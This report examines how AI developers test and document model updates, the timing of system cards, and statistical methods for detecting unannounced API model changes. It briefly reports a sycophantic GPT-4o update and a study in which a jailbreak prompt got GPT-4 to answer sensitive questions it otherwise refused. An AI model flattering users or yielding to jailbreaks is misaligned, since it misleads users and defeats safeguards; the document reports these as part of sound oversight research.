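Some faults can only be found in live use. For example, a test on a correctly configured server can't detect that other requests are going to the wrong server. In the GPT-4o update and both episodes at Anthropic, live use exposed problems that reasonable offline tests had missed.

But users' complaints did the most to expose these faults. OpenAI's planned comparison favoured the faulty model, and the evidence against that model came after the full release. Complaints are an unreliable warning when a fault is subtle or the users it harms like it. They also arrive after the harm and, as Anthropic found, can be hard to distinguish from the routine grumbling about any popular product. In a better trial, the developer would measure known risks such as sycophancy directly, decide in advance which results would stop the rollout, and keep some users on the old version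 long enough to reveal slow effects.

Even a trial on 1% of ChatGPT's users in 2025 would have exposed about five million people. That is tolerable when the fault is an irritating personality, but not when it causes harm that a rollback can't undo, and a single case of such harm would barely change the average result. OpenAI's process rightly puts safety checks before the A/B test, and a favourable result from users can't make up for a skipped dangerous-capability test.

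## When safety documents appear and which version they describe

Outsiders learn what a developer tested mainly from its system card or model card. The card helps them only if it appears while they are still deciding whether to rely on the model and they know which version it describes. In 2025 most disputes were about timing, because several prominent models came out with no card. By 2026 OpenAI was publishing cards for its main models on release day, but it changed the models so often that it became hard to tell which card described which model.

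### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, without a safety document, and promoted it as its most capable model yet. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that nothing had appeared. Google began selling access to a preview on April 4 and published a short model card on April 16. It revised the card on May 9 and published a full technical report in June, the month the model became generally available.

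The card came 22 days after the first release and 12 days after Google started charging for the model. The paid March preview lasted 32 days before Google redirected its name, so its customers had no card for more than a third of that time.

Google had made three relevant promises. In July 2023, Google and other companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover safety evaluations (including dangerous capabilities, where it was responsible to disclose them), significant limitations, effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. That October, Google also committed to a G7 code with a similar reporting clause.

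In Seoul in May 2024, Google promised "public transparency" about how it carried out its safety commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. It also promised to share the more sensitive details with its home government and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, played in assessing its models. These promises were voluntary, unlike the legal duties that came later, and the passages Nolan and Kahn quote include no deadline.

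### Whether an experimental release needed a card

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a card because it considered the model experimental. By that reasoning, Google could wait to publish one until it had collected feedback from a limited release and was ready for the production launch.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) sets out a policy of one detailed technical report per model family, with the next one due after the 2.5 series became generally available. The policy has some merit, because Google replaced the March model within six weeks and a long report on it would soon have been out of date.

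The critics had the better argument. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was limited only in name, since programmers could use the experimental version for free and paying customers soon had a preview. The White House pledge depended on whether a release was public and how powerful the model was, and Nolan and Kahn thought it almost certainly covered this one. Some models, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro, never reach general availability, so a card held until then might never appear. Google published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro two months before it released the finished model, which suggests that it could have written one in March.

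Google said it had tested the model before release, but outsiders lacked the evidence to judge whether the tests were any good. Some critics overstated the problem, including Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who told Fortune that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Kevin Bankston, who advised the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, complained more narrowly that companies were failing to keep their voluntary promises. OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after release, and critics had found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and thin. Bankston wanted lawmakers to write clear transparency requirements.

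Sixty UK lawmakers accused Google on August 29 of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for safety reports and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. The institute's involvement was new information, because in April Google had not answered Fortune's question about government testing. Google's reply left open when a model card is due, which the lawmakers' definition of deployment would have settled.

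### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers without a system card on April 14, 2025, two days before Google's card appeared. A spokesperson gave a different reason from Google's, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI later added that the model did not introduce new ways of interacting with it or surpass o3 in intelligence. In May the company included GPT-4.1 in a new public collection of safety test results.

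OpenAI's reason fits the 2023 pledge better than Google's did, because the pledge covers only models beyond the state of the art. But that reason is a poor rule for deciding what users need to know. OpenAI was withdrawing GPT-4.5 from the API, so some programmers had to leave a model that had a system card and were offered GPT-4.1, which had none. Shortly after GPT-4.1's release, AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that it gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o after further training on insecure code. A card might not have included that test, but the finding shows that a model can have safety problems worth reporting even if it isn't a frontier model.

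xAI could use neither excuse for Grok 4. It launched the model on July 9, 2025 as a finished flagship, called it the most intelligent in the world, and published no card. Unlike Google and OpenAI, xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the ones in Seoul. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch without safety documentation "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised it publicly. Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI had skipped a card of its own three months earlier. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. The card came on August 20, 42 days after the launch.

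Safety documents for updates to existing products can also be late. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would respond better to people in distress. OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) 24 days later, a slightly longer delay than Google's. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The delay mattered less than Google's in one respect, because the update improved the safety of a model that already had a card. The addendum identified the baseline as the August 15 version, so readers knew which two models OpenAI was comparing.

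### One Gemini card for two models

Google faced the same problem when it published its revised Gemini card, three days after releasing the May version. The original card had called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", a name that now fit the May model better. Google relabelled the March model "Experimental (03-25)" and the new one "Preview (05-06)", but a few older sentences still used "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" without a date for results from the March model. For its capability benchmarks, Google gave the exact model names it had requested through its API, which is more precise than what many later cards provide.

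Google had just moved customers to the May version, and the two columns of benchmark results let them compare it with the earlier one. The May version scored higher on two coding tests and lower, by less than four points each time, on the other nine benchmarks with figures for both versions. On recall from long texts, for example, its score fell from 94.5% to 93.0%. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise, but together they give some support to developers' complaints that they had lost a better general model. Google said that the versions performed similarly and that the new one was significantly better at code.

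Most of the May version's column for dangerous capabilities reads "N/A", so readers can see which tests Google skipped. Google reasoned from the March results that the new version was unlikely to reach a critical level in biology, machine learning research or deception. It did repeat some of the tests in cybersecurity, where the March model had crossed an alert threshold. The May version solved 22 of the 48 challenges in the main set, compared with 21 for the March model. Google also repeated its child safety assessment.

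The card is less helpful on ordinary safety. Google gives only the change in rule-breaking relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, so readers can't tell whether violations remained common. Text violations were 8.6 percentage points lower for the May version and 7.0 points lower for the March one. Google also warned that it had changed its tests, so the figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards.

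### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, the day its limited preview began, and another on July 9, at the general release. A third document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), followed on August 6, but it describes new models that reuse the names GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The new models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model behind most ChatGPT conversations. Free users and Go subscribers got a new default model, while Plus and Pro subscribers got the new Sol with a slider for how much effort it puts into an answer. People who used Sol or Luna in Codex or ChatGPT Work stayed on the earlier versions. A Plus or Pro subscriber who switched from an ordinary chat to Codex could therefore be using two different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card distinguishes them only by month, as "August" and "July", and the product name did not include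 the month.

OpenAI treated the August models as equivalent to July's under its safety framework, gave them the same ratings and safeguards, and relied partly on the earlier tests. It did not test for AI self-improvement because Sol's general abilities were similar to July's. It ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final checkpoints and stated that it had added no new training aimed at cyber skills before launch. It skipped one of three tests for the highest level of biological risk because a majority decided the outcome and results on the other two were already below their thresholds. Each choice is reasonable for a modest update, and OpenAI disclosed all of them, but readers of the August card also need the July card for the missing results and the description of the safeguards.

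The card has little data comparing the two Sols. Two biology tables include both, and August's model did slightly worse in each (5.27% against 7.6% on predicting which proteins bind, for instance). The tables for ordinary safety have no column for July's model. They compare the August models with the ones OpenAI replaced in ChatGPT. That is the right comparison for ChatGPT users, but Codex users can't tell from it whether the other Sol is safer.

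### Reading the August comparison table

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May, documented it in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and updated the model later that month and again in June. OpenAI's safety tables have a separate column for each version. The table below shows some of the results. Each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules, in conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly.

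| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
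| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |

These columns show how much a minor update can change. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes OpenAI's release notes for the May update, which describe a model that is easier to read and more natural in conversation, with fewer bullet points. Yet the score for sexual content rose from 0.836 to 0.989 between the original version and the May one. Readers could not have predicted this improvement from the notes, and similar notes would have been no more informative if the score had fallen.

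The most worrying result is in the first row. In these tests, another program plays a distressed or manipulative user and adapts to the model's replies over a long conversation. Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, against 0.967 for the June update, so the share of messages that broke the rules tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression. But Sol did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant and the May update, so a reader who could compare it only with the original card's model would have seen an improvement.

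OpenAI also reported no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance when it tried the model on live users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the live and offline tests disagreed. Both results could be right, because the offline tests used deliberately difficult simulated users and left out filters that presumably protected real users.

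Readers can't judge how much the live result should reassure them, because OpenAI's card omits the number of conversations checked, the rates of bad responses and how OpenAI recognised them. Suppose the old model gave a bad reply in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations about self-harm, and the new model in 3 of every 1,000. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions, OpenAI would need to check about 7,800 such conversations per version to detect this difference reliably. ChatGPT has enough users to supply them, so the live trial could be strong evidence, but it would be very weak evidence if OpenAI checked only a few hundred.

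Sample size is a problem in the offline tests too. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Sol and the June update in any category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content, where Sol did worse. But every extremism score is a multiple of 1/53, to three decimal places, which suggests that the test had only 53 conversations. Sol's fall from 0.943 to 0.906 would then be a difference of two conversations. With so few, rule-breaking would have to rise from about 6% to roughly 25% before OpenAI could expect to detect it, so the test could have missed a smaller increase.

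The settings also limit what the scores cover. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest effort level, since most people use the model that way, and the capability tests at the highest. That is a sensible way to estimate typical behaviour and maximum danger. But Plus and Pro subscribers could raise the effort level, and the safety tables don't show how Sol behaves at higher settings.

OpenAI warns that scores in different cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. A newer card's figure for an old model may also differ from the one published at that model's launch. OpenAI collects test cases that its current models get wrong, so it has to replace them as the models improve, and a score of 0.95 on the new set may represent a safer model than 0.97 on the old one. Nobody can therefore build a history by copying figures from successive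 cards. Readers can only compare the versions that OpenAI chose to put in one table, and its choice varied within the August card. The health table has a single column for GPT-5.5 Instant, which should be the latest version according to OpenAI's general note, but the same heading in the safety tables refers to the original version. This makes it unclear how much of Sol's 15.6-point gain on questions from clinicians came with the August update.

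### Scores for users under 18

OpenAI first published separate results for users under 18 in the August card. Sol scored 0.808 on conversations about eating disorders, up from 0.635 for the June update, and 0.865 on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, up from 0.725. Its scores on self-harm and sexual content were above 0.97. Its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.937 to 0.921.

OpenAI's commentary on these figures is confusing because OpenAI mentions gains but then reports no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. A rise from 0.635 to 0.808 would be statistically insignificant in an ordinary test only with fewer than about 50 independent prompts per version. Other scores in the same row differ by as little as 0.002, which would be hard to get from so few prompts without repeated runs. OpenAI was probably referring only to the categories that barely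 changed, but it does not say so.

An outside assessment was much less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on October 7, reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode on August 18. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, and some of its funding comes from companies whose products it evaluates. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have, though it still refused explicit sexual roleplay. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for children and found that some protections had worsened with the new mode.

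This doesn't contradict OpenAI's high scores, because a reply can obey every rule about self-harm and still fail to suggest a helpline. But the August card shows a weakness in the before-and-after comparison. The institute ran its first round in July and early August and treated the launch of teen mode as a natural experiment, but OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on August 6, after much of the first round and before the second. Some of the deterioration could therefore be due to the new models rather than teen mode. The cause hardly matters to a parent, since the child gets the combined product, but a developer or regulator would need to know it to fix the problem.

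OpenAI updated the models again that autumn. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, has a section on under-18 users, but the measure it uses has a different name from August's and may also test something different. By September OpenAI had renamed its main score "safe completion rate" and widened it to include a model's actions as well as its words. It had also started describing its under-18 results as measured with the protections for minors in place. Any difference between the August and October under-18 scores could therefore reflect a change in the test as well as a change in the model.

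### Following one model through several documents

The October card covers more than the August one. For example, it adds a section on alignment, with tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. It gives far more information about a mid-cycle update to two models than programmers got about the entire GPT-4.1 release.

Someone who wanted to know how safe "GPT-6 Luna" was had to choose between three documents published within just over five weeks. OpenAI documented GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents as more affordable models trained with methods similar to those behind GPT-6 Astra, on September 22 in an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The October 7 card described updated models with the same names. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another addendum, for an update to GPT-6 Luna on October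 29.

The version numbers don't help much either. The GPT-6 Sol described in October's card is newer than GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on September 29. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents GPT-6.1 Terra, although Astra is a different and more powerful model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, again covers Astra and Sol in a single document.

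OpenAI now keeps a dated log of changes to some of its cards. The log for the Astra card has six entries from the first month. On September 9, OpenAI clarified the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart to reduce confusion. On September 22, it corrected Astra's health scores, which had come from a misconfigured test. Anyone who copied the old scores can see from the log why they differ from the current ones.

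### How Google and Anthropic document updates

Google has largely abandoned its spring 2025 position on experimental models. When it released Gemini 3 Pro Preview that November, it published a model card the same day, along with a separate report on severe risks under its Frontier Safety Framework. The model never reached general availability, so under the old approach it might never have had either document. A redirect can still mean that the card for the model a customer requested doesn't describe the model that responds, as happened to customers whose requests for gemini-2.5-pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

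Anthropic's cards are easier to match to models because the company does not normally put new weights behind an existing full model name. An update gets a new number and its own documentation, which for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 was an addendum to the previous generation's card. Anthropic's cards also tend to be fuller. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, described OpenAI's June card as a light read that lacked much of what an Anthropic card includes. But even a long card covers only what the company tested before release, so users learned about later faults in Anthropic's servers and in Claude Code from incident reports.

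Timing has clearly improved since 2025, at least for prominent releases:

| Release | Date | First card or addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | March 25, 2025 | 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 42 days later |
| ChatGPT default model, October update | October 3, 2025 | 24 days later |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 18, 2025 | Same day |
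| GPT-5.6, limited preview | June 26, 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | August 6, 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 | Same day |

The earlier rows include the cases that caused complaints, and all the 2026 rows are OpenAI's, so the table probably exaggerates the improvement across the industry. Still, OpenAI went from publishing nothing about a new model in April 2025 to publishing a full set of safety tests with an update to ChatGPT sixteen months later. It also reported a regression on self-harm that it could have left out.

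Precision has improved less. A company that puts several models behind one name could print an exact version identifier on each card and show the same identifier in the product, much as Google's API returns the version that answered. It could also state how many conversations each test contains. OpenAI already gives confidence intervals for some of the jailbreak tests in the Astra card. When it changed some of its alignment tests in September, it also reran Astra on the revised tests and published the results in the appendix with those for Sol and Luna. Doing this for every version still in service would have added a column for July's Sol to the safety tables in the August card.

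## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

A version identifier on a card or in an API response is the developer's own account of what it runs, so customers who want to check it have to test the model's answers. The best-known early test, in 2023, found a dramatic change in GPT-4, but much of the apparent change was due to the choice of questions.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. In the first draft, each version was asked to reason step by step about whether 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune* that ChatGPT had gone from solving a simple maths problem 98% of the time to just 2%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and the paper seemed to confirm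 it.

However, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The March version often listed the possible divisors and declared that none worked without doing the divisions. Its near-perfect score therefore came mostly from its habit of answering "prime", which had reversed by June. Zaharia confirmed that the original paper was not accusing OpenAI of degrading the model on purpose.

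In the final version of the paper, from October 2023, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy on the larger set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a drop of 33 points, compared with 95 in the earlier version of the paper. The June version of GPT-4 labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its score was about what it would have been if it had given the same answer every time.

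The March version's 84% is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the models were "equally awful". If that version did as well on the primes as it did in the first draft, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues did not exclude even numbers and others that are easy to recognise as composite.

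The paper also tests tasks that don't involve primes. The table gives GPT-4's results on most of them and, where the paper states it, the number of questions.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting "happy numbers", with step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Directly answering sensitive questions (100) | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answering the same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78.0% | 31.0% |
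| Giving an opinion in a survey (1,506) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems solved, running the answer as written (50) | 52% | 10% |
| Programming problems solved, after removing non-code text (50) | 52% | 70% |
| Questions that need several facts, using an automated search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

A number is "happy" if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4 also improved by about two points on 467 visual puzzles. GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4, and on the first set of primes its score rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

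### Changed behaviour and changed capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection rests on the difference between *capability*, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, and *behaviour*, what it does with a particular prompt. The programming results show this most clearly. Chen and colleagues asked for code only, but the June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which therefore failed when they ran it unedited. Once they removed the extra text, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, against 26 for the March version. Some of that gain may be chance, given so few problems, but there is no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

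The results from the search agent, built with a software kit called LangChain, were misleading in the opposite direction. The agent needed GPT-4 to write each reply in a set format, and the March version often didn't. In one case GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the agent returned an error because it couldn't read the reply. The jump from 1.2% to 37.8% is therefore probably due more to better formatting than to greater knowledge.

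Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March and June versions scored about the same on happy numbers, at 27.0% and 32.0%. The instruction added 56.6 percentage points in March but only 3.2 in June. This suggests that the June version had mostly stopped responding to the instruction rather than lost the ability to add. Proving that the ability survived would require a prompt that restored the higher March score. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence of lost capability, and that people now needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

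A success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. This matters most for dangerous capabilities. The June version answered only 5% of the sensitive questions when Chen and colleagues asked them plainly, but 31% when they used the jailbreak. It refused more often than before and was harder to jailbreak, but it could still produce many of the answers it normally withheld.

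Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that capabilities come from the first large training run, which developers don't repeat, so routine updates should mostly change behaviour. That assumption was sensible in 2023 but is weaker now that developers get much of their improvement from post-training, and an update that keeps the same base model may well add new abilities.

For a business with working software, the distinction may not matter. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, because the June version capitalised the first letter. A program that looks for "[yes]" would stop working after a change that a person would barely notice.

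### Comparing two samples of text

Chen and colleagues knew they had two different models because OpenAI had labelled them. A customer looking for an unannounced change can see only a model's answers, and repeated benchmark tests are expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

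Answers also vary when the model hasn't changed, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, and 2.8% of the answers differed between the two runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed. A tester therefore has to check whether a difference is larger than the model's ordinary variation.

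A *permutation test* is a common way to check whether a model has changed. The tester collects answers before and after a suspected change and measures how far apart the two groups are. Software then mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the distance again, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits are at least as far apart as the real groups, the tester concludes that the model has changed. A stricter limit gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes.

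The simplest methods turn each text into a number. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as word count, emotional tone and how predictable an older model, GPT-2, found the text. They compared samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the share of each sample that falls below a given value. If 60% of the old texts but 45% of the new ones are under 200 words, for instance, the gap at 200 words is 15 percentage points. The test finds the largest gap at any value and calculates how likely a gap that large would be by chance.

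Dima and colleagues compared 22,000 texts from each of two successive OpenAI models and found that the largest gap in predictability was 36.5 points. They also mixed the two models' texts to imitate a change partway through sampling. They could detect a difference of four or five percentage points in the mix, but not a difference of one point. They tested retired and openly available models and did not look for secret changes in a live service.

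### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers directly. They send 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage, and collect about ten continuations of each from both sources. They then take pairs of continuations of the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the two sources, A and B, is

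$$D = \overline{k}_{AA} + \overline{k}_{BB} - 2\,\overline{k}_{AB}$$

where $\overline{k}_{AA}$ and $\overline{k}_{BB}$ are the average numbers of matches within each source, and $\overline{k}_{AB}$ is the average between them. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero.

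The comparison sample can come from the same API at an earlier date, so the method works for models whose weights are secret. Gao and colleagues tested it on models altered in known ways, including *quantization*, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. With ten answers per prompt, it detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Swaps of one whole model for another, like the Gemini redirect of May 2025, were easier to detect. The method missed such swaps only between some closely related Llama models.

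In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own weights. The test's false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, so fewer than one such result would be expected by chance. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team disclosed this connection and published its code and data.

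A detectable difference doesn't prove that a model is worse or that a company is dishonest. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of comparison on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face and found a difference in every trial. They traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. After they restored the space, the test found a difference in only about 21% of trials. Some of the eleven Llama results could have similarly minor causes.

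### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues' own method avoids this weakness, but the tester must have the model's weights and run a trusted copy locally. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the tester requests one answer from the API and generates 100 answers with the local copy.

The local copy then scores all 101 answers. At each step of an answer, it ranks every possible next token from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks. A low score means the trusted model could easily have written the answer. The tester notes where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere, so over 100 prompts the positions should be spread evenly. A second statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, checks whether they are.

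This method detected a change within the first pass of fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on 500 examples. It was usually better than model equality testing at detecting 4-bit quantized models, but neither method could reliably detect the more precise 8-bit ones. In tests of live services, it flagged a small Llama model in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. Customers of GPT, Claude or Gemini can't use it because those models' weights are secret.

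### Tracking next-token probabilities

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called *logprobs*, along with the answer. Logprobs contain far more information than the chosen token alone. If the probability of "Hello" falls from 62% to 58%, a customer who sees only the chosen token would need thousands of answers to notice.

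Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token and record its logprobs. They repeat this, average the values for each token, and calculate

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\overline{a}_i^{\text{before}} - \overline{a}_i^{\text{after}}\right|$$

where $\overline{a}_i$ is the average logprob of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of different tokens they saw. A permutation test shows whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce. The prompt has nothing to do with the change they are looking for. It works because fine-tuning usually shifts all of a model's weights slightly, which affects even its reply to "x".

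The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that alters the model much less, was harder to detect. The method's main limitation is that it needs logprobs, and only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of models, returned them.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with public weights. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints and one on xAI's, for Grok 4. When they asked some of the companies about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The 37 cases are probably a mixture of new weights, new software and a few false alarms, but outsiders can't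 tell how many of each.

### B3IT and the nearly tied prompt

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity without logprobs. B3IT depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the highest-scoring token and so give the same answer every time. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied for the highest score, tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic determine which one the model chooses. Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt with such a tie a "border input".

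Testers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. Suppose one such prompt is sometimes followed by "The" and sometimes by "A". The counts below are invented.

| Sample | "The" | "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Before, 50 requests | 26 | 24 |
| A week later, model unchanged, 10 requests | 6 | 4 |
| A month later, after a small update, 10 requests | 10 | 0 |

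Suppose the update raised the model's internal score for "The" by 0.02 relative to "A". At a temperature of 1, the chance of "The" would rise from 50% to only 50.5%, and by the earlier formula for comparing two versions, the tester would need about 157,000 answers from each version to detect this reliably. At temperature zero, the update breaks the tie, so if 0.02 is more than the rounding noise, the model now outputs "The" every time, and ten answers are enough to detect the change.

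The tester can also calculate the risk of a false alarm. If the model is unchanged and $k$ tokens are equally likely, the chance that at least one of them fails to appear in one of the two samples is at most

$$k\left[\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{b} + \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{a}\right]$$

where $b$ is the number of requests in the first sample and $a$ the number in the second. With two tokens, 50 requests before and 10 after, this is about 0.2%, or 1 in 512. That is very good for a single test, but a tester who ran it every hour could expect about 17 false alarms a year. With only three later requests the risk is 25%, which is one reason to use several prompts. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to each of five such prompts only about once in a thousand tests.

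Chauvin and colleagues tested live services by sending five prompts three times each, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the results stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four more. They found changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, recording that on January 29 the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model. A separate search found usable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how much effort the search took.

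### Accuracy and cost

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Smallest change detected in tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | Answers only | Thousands of generated texts | 4-point change in a mixture of two models | 5% limit; none in five checks of unchanged models |
| Model equality testing | Answers, plus earlier answers or public weights | Under $1 per check; about $146 a year if hourly | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time | 5% limit in simulations, 1% on live services |
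| Rank-based test | Answers and the model's weights | 100 short answers, plus a computer able to run the model | Within one pass of fine-tuning on 500 examples | 5% limit; 6–9% for the same model on different hardware |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | $0.14 a year if hourly | One step of fine-tuning | Set by the tester; unknown on live services |
| B3IT | Answers at the lowest temperature | $2.20 a year if hourly | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably | Set by the tester; unknown on live services |

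The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's price and come from the two papers by Chauvin and colleagues, who designed the cheapest methods. The methods' sensitivity is not strictly comparable across papers because the researchers altered different models in different ways.

Chauvin and colleagues score B3IT and logprob tracking by the chance that the method rates a changed model as more likely to have changed than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. B3IT scored about 0.9 across all the changes they tried and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. At the same cost, the best version of model equality testing scored 0.61.

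### What an alarm leaves open

None of these methods can identify the cause of a change, because new weights, an edited system prompt, quantization and different server software can all alter the answers. In one of the 37 cases from 2025, the probabilities stayed the same but were listed with different tokens, probably because the company had made a superficial change to how it converts numbers into text.

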